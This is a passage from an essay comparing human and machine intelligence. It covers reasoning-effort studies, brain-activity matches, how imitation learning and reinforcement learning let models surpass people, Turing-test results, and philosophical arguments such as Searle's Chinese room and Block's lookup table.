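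People took longer over sums that needed a carry when the sums were written in numerals, but not reliably when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also used more tokens for sums in numerals that needed a carry. Hu and Wang found that it reproduced the human pattern better than a smaller version did. The length of the input can't easily explain this similarity. But given the results of the addition experiments, it doesn't follow that the model carries as people do.

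Hu and Wang tried to test whether the match depends on the model's reasoning effort, which they set to low, medium or high. The match hardly changed, but the token counts hardly changed either, especially on arithmetic, so this is weak evidence that the match is robust.

They also cite a more telling result from earlier work that Hu led. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, the small models kept the style, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The larger models had learned through reinforcement learning and had acquired humanlike effort, though nobody had set that as a goal. In this case, imitation preserved the appearance of humanlike reasoning but lost much of that effort.

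The match also doesn't extend to every task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where people had to choose an explanation, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B remained after the researchers allowed for question length, which affects reading time. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 made-up words, found no general correspondence, although OpenAI's o4-mini showed a positive one. In the test with conflicting letters, people slow down when the letters conflict, but the models' reasoning was equally long either way.

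There is also some doubt about what the tokens measure. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment in which strings of dots worked about as well as readable reasoning, so the written steps needn't be the steps that produce the answer. De Varda and his colleagues accept that the traces don't transparently show the computation. They argue that people and models match at the level of what a rational solver would do. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which found the same correlation for decisions about moderating online content, likewise says that its result doesn't establish any connection at the level of the algorithm. On that reading, people and models both think more about problems that require more thought, as Griffiths's account of metareasoning would predict for anything whose thinking uses limited resources.

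### Predicting brain activity

Brain scans seem to let researchers compare people and language models on more than behaviour. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 424*, describes a study that used scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. For each pair of photographs, the researchers calculated how different the brain's responses were and how different a language model's representations of the two captions were. These differences correlated across several higher visual areas, so when those areas responded similarly to two scenes, the model tended to represent their captions similarly.

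This method can compare a brain with a list of numbers because it compares only the pattern of similarities. Two systems can therefore match on this measure but use the information in different ways. People also wrote the captions after looking at the photographs and deciding what was worth mentioning, so they had already done much of the visual processing before the model received any input.

*Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, used a more active task, comparing a reasoning model and several other kinds of program with people who learned unfamiliar games in a brain scanner. According to *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us*, an online summary of the work, there were 32 players, and the best reasoning models learned the games much as people did. The models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as the internal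 activity of specialised reinforcement-learning programs did. However, the match came from how the model represented the state of the game at each moment, not from its later reasoning. Orr and colleagues' objection to Centaur's brain-scan results applies here too, since a player and a model both have to register where the walls and enemies are, whatever they do with that information.

### The dispute over convergence

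Results like these have encouraged the convergence hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs and training data come to represent the world in similar ways, and perhaps in the same way as brains. The usual explanation is that they all learn about the same world, and there may be a limited number of good ways to represent it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, goes much further and argues that a system trained to predict human text will in the limit recover what generated the text, the brain's language networks.

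The reading experiments are a problem for that stronger version. If better prediction led towards the brain's own process, the best predictors should match human readers most closely, but since about 2022 they have matched them less well. A defender could say that reading times are a crude measure, or that current models are nowhere near the limit, but would then need another reason to expect the trend to reverse again.

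Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a broad conclusion from the study of photographs. He suggested that the very different hardware and constraints of brains and language models "may not matter for high-level cognition", and added that the models have "as rich an inner representation of reality as ourselves". Anthropic later wrote, in July 2026, that the internals of its model Claude are organised in a way "reminiscent of our own minds".

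The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Clark in *LLMs are not like you and me*. He grants that brains and networks have some similarities, such as detecting simple features and building them up into complex ones. But he compares them to cars and rockets, which both separate passengers from machinery but travel in different ways. Marcus thinks that language models never form proper models of the world, and he gives examples of mistakes that a sensible person with Wikipedia would avoid. When he asked GPT-5 for a picture of Canada's prime ministers, it included Jean Chrétien twice and gave another man a date of death earlier than his date of birth.

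Marcus is right that a shared feature doesn't make two systems work alike, and Clark's study can't support the broad conclusion he draws from it. But the mistakes are from 2025, and newer models may not make them. Marcus's "never" is also stronger than his evidence. In the orbit experiments described earlier, one network failed to learn anything like Newton's law, but another came much closer after researchers changed how it received its data.

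*Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, an Experience Machines blog post, takes a middle position between two imaginary opponents. The "Sneerer" dismisses language models because they only predict text and make things up. The "Defender" replies that people also predict and make things up. The post finds fault with both. Saying that a model "just" predicts text doesn't explain why GPT-5 is a competent coding assistant and GPT-2 wasn't, and learning to predict can require other abilities. But people predict different things from models, including their own movements and the state of their bodies, and they make things up in different patterns and probably for different reasons.

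The post recommends studying which errors a system makes, and in what pattern, as psychologists do with people. One of its examples is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to work out that B is A, which suggests that it stores facts differently from people. On the card-sorting test, the models scored low and also showed a different pattern of errors from people. Healthy adults' most common mistake was to keep using the old rule after it had changed, which they did in 12% of their answers. Models given the same kind of instructions did this in 2% to 9% of their answers and made other mistakes in at least 60%, apparently because they had seldom settled on a rule in the first place.

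## How a system trained on people comes to surpass them

In step 2 of his argument, Lawrence claims that a machine can come very close to matching people, which leaves open whether it can surpass them. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. But a language model has millions of demonstrators, who make different mistakes and know different things, and developers usually train it on results as well.

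### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, although no adviser does better than 70%. With 101 such advisers, it would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

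This depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Suppose the advisers all learned from the same textbook, and the book is wrong about 20% of the questions. If they still score 70% overall, they must be right 87.5% of the time on the rest. A vote of three then gets 95.7% of those remaining questions right but repeats all of the textbook's errors, so its overall score is 0.8 × 95.7% = 76.6%. Adding more advisers would help a little, but could never raise the score above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate falls only to the share of cases where something the members have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

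Language models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weak models outvoting a strong one, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped most among the more accurate models.

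A single model can hold this kind of vote among the people it learned from. Suppose 70% of players find the right move in some chess position and 30% blunder. As in the cup-and-shelf example, a perfect imitator will reproduce those shares and blunder 30% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that if every source contributes equally to every situation, such an imitator can't beat the best of them, because its score is just their average. But developers can change a setting called the temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to

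p^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the model plays the right move 84% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it almost always does. It then plays what most of the players would play instead of copying their whole range.

To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers on text records of games from the chess website Lichess, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at close to 1500. This is a big jump for the first model, since by the usual rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93%. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

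The third model didn't surpass its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. If most players at that level misunderstand the same kind of position, voting can't correct the mistake. The study demonstrates averaging, and the researchers say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Even the improved models were only about as strong as the chess program Stockfish on its easiest setting.

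They also prove that a model can beat a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random. So the ceiling in *What Broke & Why* applies to the demonstrator's consistent errors but not to random ones.

### Combining specialists

Voting works best when everybody has a view on everything. In practice, people write more about what they know, which gives an imitator another advantage. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an even mixture of the two subjects, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text scores

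0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

on both subjects, without any change of temperature.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated experts writing about invented people and places, so the model couldn't have seen the facts before. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on text from enough of them answered almost perfectly, as long as the experts mostly kept to their own subjects. In a separate test of averaging, 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The model still got over 80% right, because the experts' false beliefs were all different and the correct answer only had to be more common than any single wrong one.

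Some questions can be answered only by combining what two specialists know. If one knows who founded a company and the other knows who that founder's mother was, neither alone can name the mother of the company's founder. A model trained on data from both answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it could write down the intermediate name first. The 34% result is modest, but no single expert could have answered any of these questions. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data had.

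Developers can also run one model for a long time or thousands of copies at once. This helps much more if there is a way to recognise a good answer. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't reveal which one. A programmer with good automatic tests could run them on every candidate program and keep one that passed.

### From human games to checkable problems

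Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves. The company then had it play against versions of itself and trained it to favour moves that led to wins. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started from the rules and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, and in chess it became much stronger than Stockfish, a leading program.

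Developers now use a related method to train language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned from tasks where a computer can check the outcome. For example, the model might attempt a maths problem eight times, scoring 1 for each correct final answer and 0 for each wrong one. A popular algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

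If all eight attempts are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. AlphaZero had less of this problem, because even when two beginners play Go badly, one of them wins. A language model usually needs to learn by imitation before any of its attempts succeed.

*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on the same programming exercises. A model that imitated solutions by other AI systems fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on competition problems, while reinforcement learning raised it to 7.4%, with a peak of 8.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 68 problems. If so, the model went from four correct answers to two with imitation and to five or six with reinforcement learning, which is very little evidence either way.

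### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a language model new abilities or just makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
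|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as good on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had many. This held for maths, programming and problems with images. On one maths test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 hard questions that the original model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.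 They conclude that this kind of training makes a model find solutions faster but doesn't extend what it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning.

On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving the small steps that make them up. For example, if a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰). If training raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time.

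Reinforcement learning has also improved agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave each model 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 251, one trained by imitation solved 247, and the original model solved 243. In the category where the difference was largest, imitation led to a net loss of four problems and reinforcement learning to a net gain of four. There was no gain in pure mathematics, which wasn't part of the training.

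Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which words accounted for a small model's improvement after reinforcement learning. Training had raised its score on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone raised the score to 13.2%.

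This result partly supports both sides. The original model wrote 96% of the text, so it must already have had much of the necessary skill. But when the researchers sharpened the original model's probabilities, much as a low temperature does, they found no consistent gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning had taught the model to make some choices it hadn't favoured before. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed may be partly avoidable.

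Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the original model can do. In experiments with small models on artificial tasks, some models could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the steps into a complete solution. After these models saw a few examples of how to combine the steps, the same kind of training led to large gains.

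Qu's explanation seems right, and part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to say a model "can solve" a problem. A model that succeeds once in 27,000 attempts can solve it in some sense, but someone who needs the answer wouldn't say so. Yue and colleagues note that, with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Most of the evidence also comes from fairly small open models, so we can't tell from it how much the largest companies' training adds. Even if training only sharpens what a model can already do, that doesn't limit the model to human level. If its best attempts are already better than most people's work, training it to produce them routinely will make it better than those people.

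### Performance in autumn 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, is useful here because it leaves a player with little to look up. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The human standard for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time, and a model's score on a level is

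(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets only 25%. People solved all 135 games, but when the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test using software that let it carry forward notes of its choice, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with other software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize, which runs the test, adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both scores in late October.

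High scores on these games may not carry over to other games. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than an older Claude model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so their developers could have trained them on similar games.

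In science and mathematics, some systems have surpassed the human experts used for comparison. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives a top score in 2025 of 93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 81.2% for human experts. A model that has read as much as many specialists combined has an obvious advantage on such a test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI claims that its model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Wide reading is a less complete explanation for this result, because if the proof is correct and new, the model can't have copied it, though it may well have combined published ideas.

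### Uneven ability

The same systems can fail at things that people find easy. In the Stanford report, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026, somebody asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. When 53 models were tested with this question, 42 recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. According to R&D World, in a follow-up study of six open models, the short distance influenced the answer at least 8.7 times as much as the purpose of the trip.

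The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI's uneven abilities in 2024. He contrasted them with human abilities, which tend to improve together from birth to adulthood, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he says AI improves fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answer, because those subjects suit reinforcement learning. There is no comparable test for good advice or good prose.

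Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the unevenness is evidence about the kind of intelligence these systems have. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this doesn't hold for AI. One of her examples is a word problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average", but they still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse.

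Mitchell concludes that if AI systems have internal models of the world, those models are not like ours. She also argues that tests for people rest on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. An employer may therefore learn a lot about a human lawyer's other abilities from a good bar exam result, but much less about a language model's.

Her point about exams is strong, but the individual failures are weaker evidence because they can disappear quickly, and some come from how people run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently settled an open mathematical problem but did badly at simple games, which at first looked like a clear example of jaggedness. OpenAI then tripled its game score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. A deep lack of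 understanding therefore could not fully explain the original score.

Unevenness also depends on the standard of comparison. People are uneven compared with a calculator, since they can follow a joke but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. AI's jagged profile shows that what is hard for a person is a poor guide to what is hard for a model, not that AI is less intelligent overall. We'd expect this if people and models work differently. It also fits Karpathy's explanation, because developers can train models most intensively on tasks that are easy to check, whether or not people find them easy to do.

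### Beyond the human record

Training on human data does not by itself limit a system to human-level ability. Even a system that only imitates people can outperform each person it learned from, and AlphaZero shows that a system can become superhuman in some domains without any human examples. Lawrence's argument doesn't depend on such a limit, since it requires machine intelligence to be different from human intelligence, which it can be while also being better.

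His conclusion gains more or less support depending on how the machine came to surpass people. A model that averages out blunders plays like a more careful version of the people it learned from, and one that combines the knowledge of specialists still got that knowledge from them. Neither departs much from human ways of answering. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results however the model reaches them, can take a model much further from those ways. Training on the human record was also one of the main reasons to expect a humanlike process, so that expectation should weaken as more of the training comes from elsewhere.

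Some resemblance to humans should remain. AlphaZero rediscovered many standard chess openings by itself, presumably because they are good for any player. Reinforcement learning also gave some models the humanlike patterns of effort described earlier. Where a problem has only a few good solutions, a machine may find the human one without having copied it.

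## Whether producing the right outputs is enough for understanding

A system that matches or beats people at a task looks as if it understands the task. Long before any machine could do this, philosophers argued about whether appearing to understand something is enough to count as understanding it. Lawrence's conclusion leaves the question open, because a machine might understand answers it reached in an unfamiliar way, or might copy people closely without understanding anything.

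### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most modern versions, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is the person.

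Turing's claims for this game were fairly modest. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and that people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument. He didn't define thinking as success in the game or say that a machine that lost couldn't think. He raised what he called a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied only that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine could play the game well. His test therefore doesn't rule out a different kind of intelligence in machines, although it can't detect one.

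Turing thought conversation could reveal more than memorised phrases, and compared the imitation game to an oral exam. Rapaport (2026) quotes his example in *Has AI Succeeded?*. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. Someone who had only memorised the poem would struggle with a series of such questions.

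### Turing tests since 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent Turing tests. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, theirs was the first study to find that judges believed models were human as often as they believed actual humans were. Two other teams have tried to make the test stricter. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish in *Cultural Competence in Context*, because they expected Finnish to be harder for a model than English.

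| Test | Model | Time limit | Judges who identified the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, online participants | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 24% of 147 games |
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 31% of 107 games |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 17 of 36, with 3 undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 36 of 37 |

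In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge talked to a person and a model at the same time. In some games, a prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges in both groups of participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human more than half the time only when it had such a prompt, so the result partly reflects the researchers' skill at inventing a character.

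If the model's messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, the judges would have been right about half the time. They were right only 24% of the time, so the messages must have differed in some consistent way that judges took for a sign of humanity. The model won the game, but the judges' errors are evidence that its outputs didn't match people's.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why judges may fail to identify a text's source. The text may contain no clues, or it may contain clues that the judges don't use. To separate these, the researchers showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. On a scale where 0 is guessing, people who had to find the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4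 and only 0.77 against GPT-5. Most people missed clues that were in GPT-5's answers. A simple statistical model using a dozen features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified those answers 92.5% of the time, and GPT-5 itself scored about 2 at finding them.

This shows that whether a machine passes can depend more on the judge than on the machine, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 understood the stories less well than people did. Punctuation and typing errors have little to do with understanding irony, and a model that learned to make more typing errors would be harder to tell apart from a person without understanding anything new.

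The Finnish judges were misled by their assumptions about what machines can do. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. They were right in only 2 and wrong in 15, usually because the model had written the colloquial answer. Segersven and Henttonen reduced their own part in the performance by asking the model to write its own prompt, though they also told it to match the length of the human's answer. They count the result as a pass because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. But with 33 decided games, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time, so it is weak evidence that they couldn't tell the model from a human.

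Temtsin and colleagues were the only team to include Turing's original comparison. Interrogators who had to tell a man from a woman were right in 16 of 37 games, so a machine would have had to fool most of its interrogators to do as well as the men. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one. This was an older model, and its prompt asked for formal language, which may have given it away. The researchers suggest that short time limits explain why other models passed, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right, and the few games that ended within five minutes all ended with a correct answer. (Interrogators could stop whenever they liked, so the quick games may simply have been the easy ones.)

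### The judge's part in the result

Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test for models to pass or fail. Models have passed with ordinary users, whom he calls "credulous" judges because they chat with a model, notice nothing wrong and treat it as intelligent. He thinks models have failed with "incredulous" judges, who are experts probing for weaknesses. On his reading, Turing's test was always about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent. He cares less about whether the machine really is intelligent than about whether people check what it tells them.

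The advice to check is sensible, but we can't tell from people's reactions whether a machine understands. In Rapaport's own example, somebody pretending to be Hamlet talked to Eliza, a 1960s program that rearranged its users' sentences and used canned replies. Eliza repeated an earlier remark at a moment when it seemed to fit, and the user had a real new insight into the play, though it was entirely the user's own work.

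Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, makes this a general criticism, arguing that the test leaves the hard question to an evaluator, who then supplies the understanding that people credit to the machine. This surely happens, but listeners also supply a great deal when they talk to other people. In the story of the kettle, the partner on the sofa worked out a whole message from the sound of boiling water, and the person in the kitchen really had understood. The listener's contribution shows only that a conversation can succeed without understanding on the other side.

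Turing hoped that asking for reasons, as in the question about the sonnet, would help show whether a machine understands. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the reasons GPT-5 gave for its judgements only partly matched the features that predicted them. People were worse than GPT-5 at spotting the AI's answers but better at saying what had guided their own judgements. Claude's account of carrying the one, described earlier, also didn't match how it had reached its answer. A false explanation doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because people invent reasons too. Rapaport gives the example of patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. But since explanations can be false, a good one is weaker evidence of understanding than Turing assumed.

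### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle asked whether a machine that gave all the right answers would understand them. He had in mind programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

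Searle imagined himself doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story about a hamburger and some questions about the story, all in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the ones the rulebook specifies. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they are about, or even that they are answers.

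The argument can be set out like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later argued more generally that programs operate on the shapes of symbols, that minds grasp what symbols mean, and that working with shapes can never by itself produce a grasp of meaning. He accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine, but he denied that anything could think merely because it was running a program.

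In the **systems reply**, many of Searle's critics argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. On this view, the first step of Searle's argument is false, because understanding might belong to the system that the program creates rather than to whoever carries out its instructions.

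Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Critics say it doesn't follow that the system understands nothing. A whole can understand what its parts don't, as a person understands English though no single neuron does. The memorised program could form a second system in the man's head, largely cut off from the one that understands English. If asked in English what a Chinese symbol means, he couldn't say, but if asked in Chinese, he would produce an answer that explained it correctly. Searle found it absurd to suppose that this second system understood Chinese. The critics have shown that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove Searle's conclusion, but they haven't shown that the system understands Chinese.

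**The robot reply** is that the room may fail to understand because its symbols aren't connected to anything. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that understanding depends on more than running a program. He then imagined the man inside the robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and some of his replies move the arms. The man still sees only symbols and understands nothing. A defender can again say that the man isn't the thing that is supposed to understand. Whether such connections can give symbols meaning is a separate dispute.

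In the **brain-simulator reply**, the program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads the story and answers. If the speaker understands, it seems odd to deny that the program does. Searle responded by replacing the symbols with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to a chart. Each valve corresponds to a connection in the speaker's brain, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation has the pattern of the firings but lacks the brain's "causal powers", meaning its ability to produce understanding.

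This answer goes much further than Lawrence does. It implies that a perfect whole brain emulation, with the same states changing according to the same rules, would still understand nothing. Neither weak nor strong equivalence would be enough for Searle. But he never identified the causal powers that neurons have and valves lack. He compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, and the comparison may be right. Without some account of what the chemistry contributes, the water-pipe example mostly shows that understanding is hard to picture in plumbing, as it also is in brain tissue.

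### What the room leaves out of view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to draw a particular reaction from the reader, and charged that it does so by misdirection. Readers imagine a man with a rulebook and some slips of paper, which is far too simple to hold a conversation. A program that could hold one would need layers of knowledge about the world, the other speaker and its own earlier answers. Dennett argued that if readers could imagine all of that, they would be much less confident that nothing in the room understood.

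The story leaves out the scale of the computation, which today's models let us estimate roughly. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the one Centaur is built on, does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion operations. A man who did one operation every second without sleeping would take over 4,400 years to produce a single token. His rulebook would be mostly a list of 70 billion numbers, and whatever the program had learned about hamburgers would be spread over many of them rather than written on a line he could look up.

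Searle replied that size and speed make no difference in principle, since shuffling more symbols is still only shuffling symbols. Dennett's charge doesn't refute this, because it gives no positive reason to think that the room understands, but it does weaken the evidence for Searle's view. The man certainly still doesn't know Chinese after 4,400 years of arithmetic, but the question is whether the whole system understands, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a system of that size.

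### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a hypothetical machine, simple in principle, to argue that producing the right outputs is not enough. Suppose a typed test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write down a sensible reply to every possible opening message, then to every message that could follow, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine just looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

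This machine would pass any test of the right length, whatever the judge asked. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking in its replies. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called "psychologism".

The table would be extraordinarily large. Each character of English carries about 1 bit of information, the figure used earlier for typists. A message of 60 characters, about a dozen words, therefore has something like 2⁶⁰ reasonably likely versions, or 10¹⁸. The number of entries multiplies by 10¹⁸ with each further message:

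| Messages from the judge | Replies the table must store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 10³⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10 | 10¹⁸¹ |

The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the machine would run out of universe before the fifth message.

Block's conclusion still holds, because he was asking what intelligence is. If producing the right outputs were enough for intelligence, even an impossible machine that produced them would have to count as intelligent. It is reasonable to require that a real mind produce its replies without such an enormous table, but that requirement concerns the inside of the machine, so anyone who makes it concedes Block's point.

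The table is, however, a very poor description of a trained network. A network with a trillion parameters has only one number for every million of those possible first messages, and the shortage is far worse by the second message. So it has to work out most of its replies from regularities that apply to many conversations. It can still behave like a table in places, such as when it recites a famous sonnet, but not throughout an open conversation with a judge who asks unpredictable questions.

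A system that fits in a data centre and can hold a long and varied conversation therefore can't be a lookup table. But this doesn't establish that the network understands. A program that compresses photographs also exploits regularities, and nobody thinks it understands what the photographs show.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not by what they are made of. On this view, a belief that it is raining is whatever state usually results from seeing or hearing rain, combines with a wish to stay dry to make a person take an umbrella, and goes away when the sky clears. This definition does not require neurons. An octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike a human's, could have such a state, and so could a computer.

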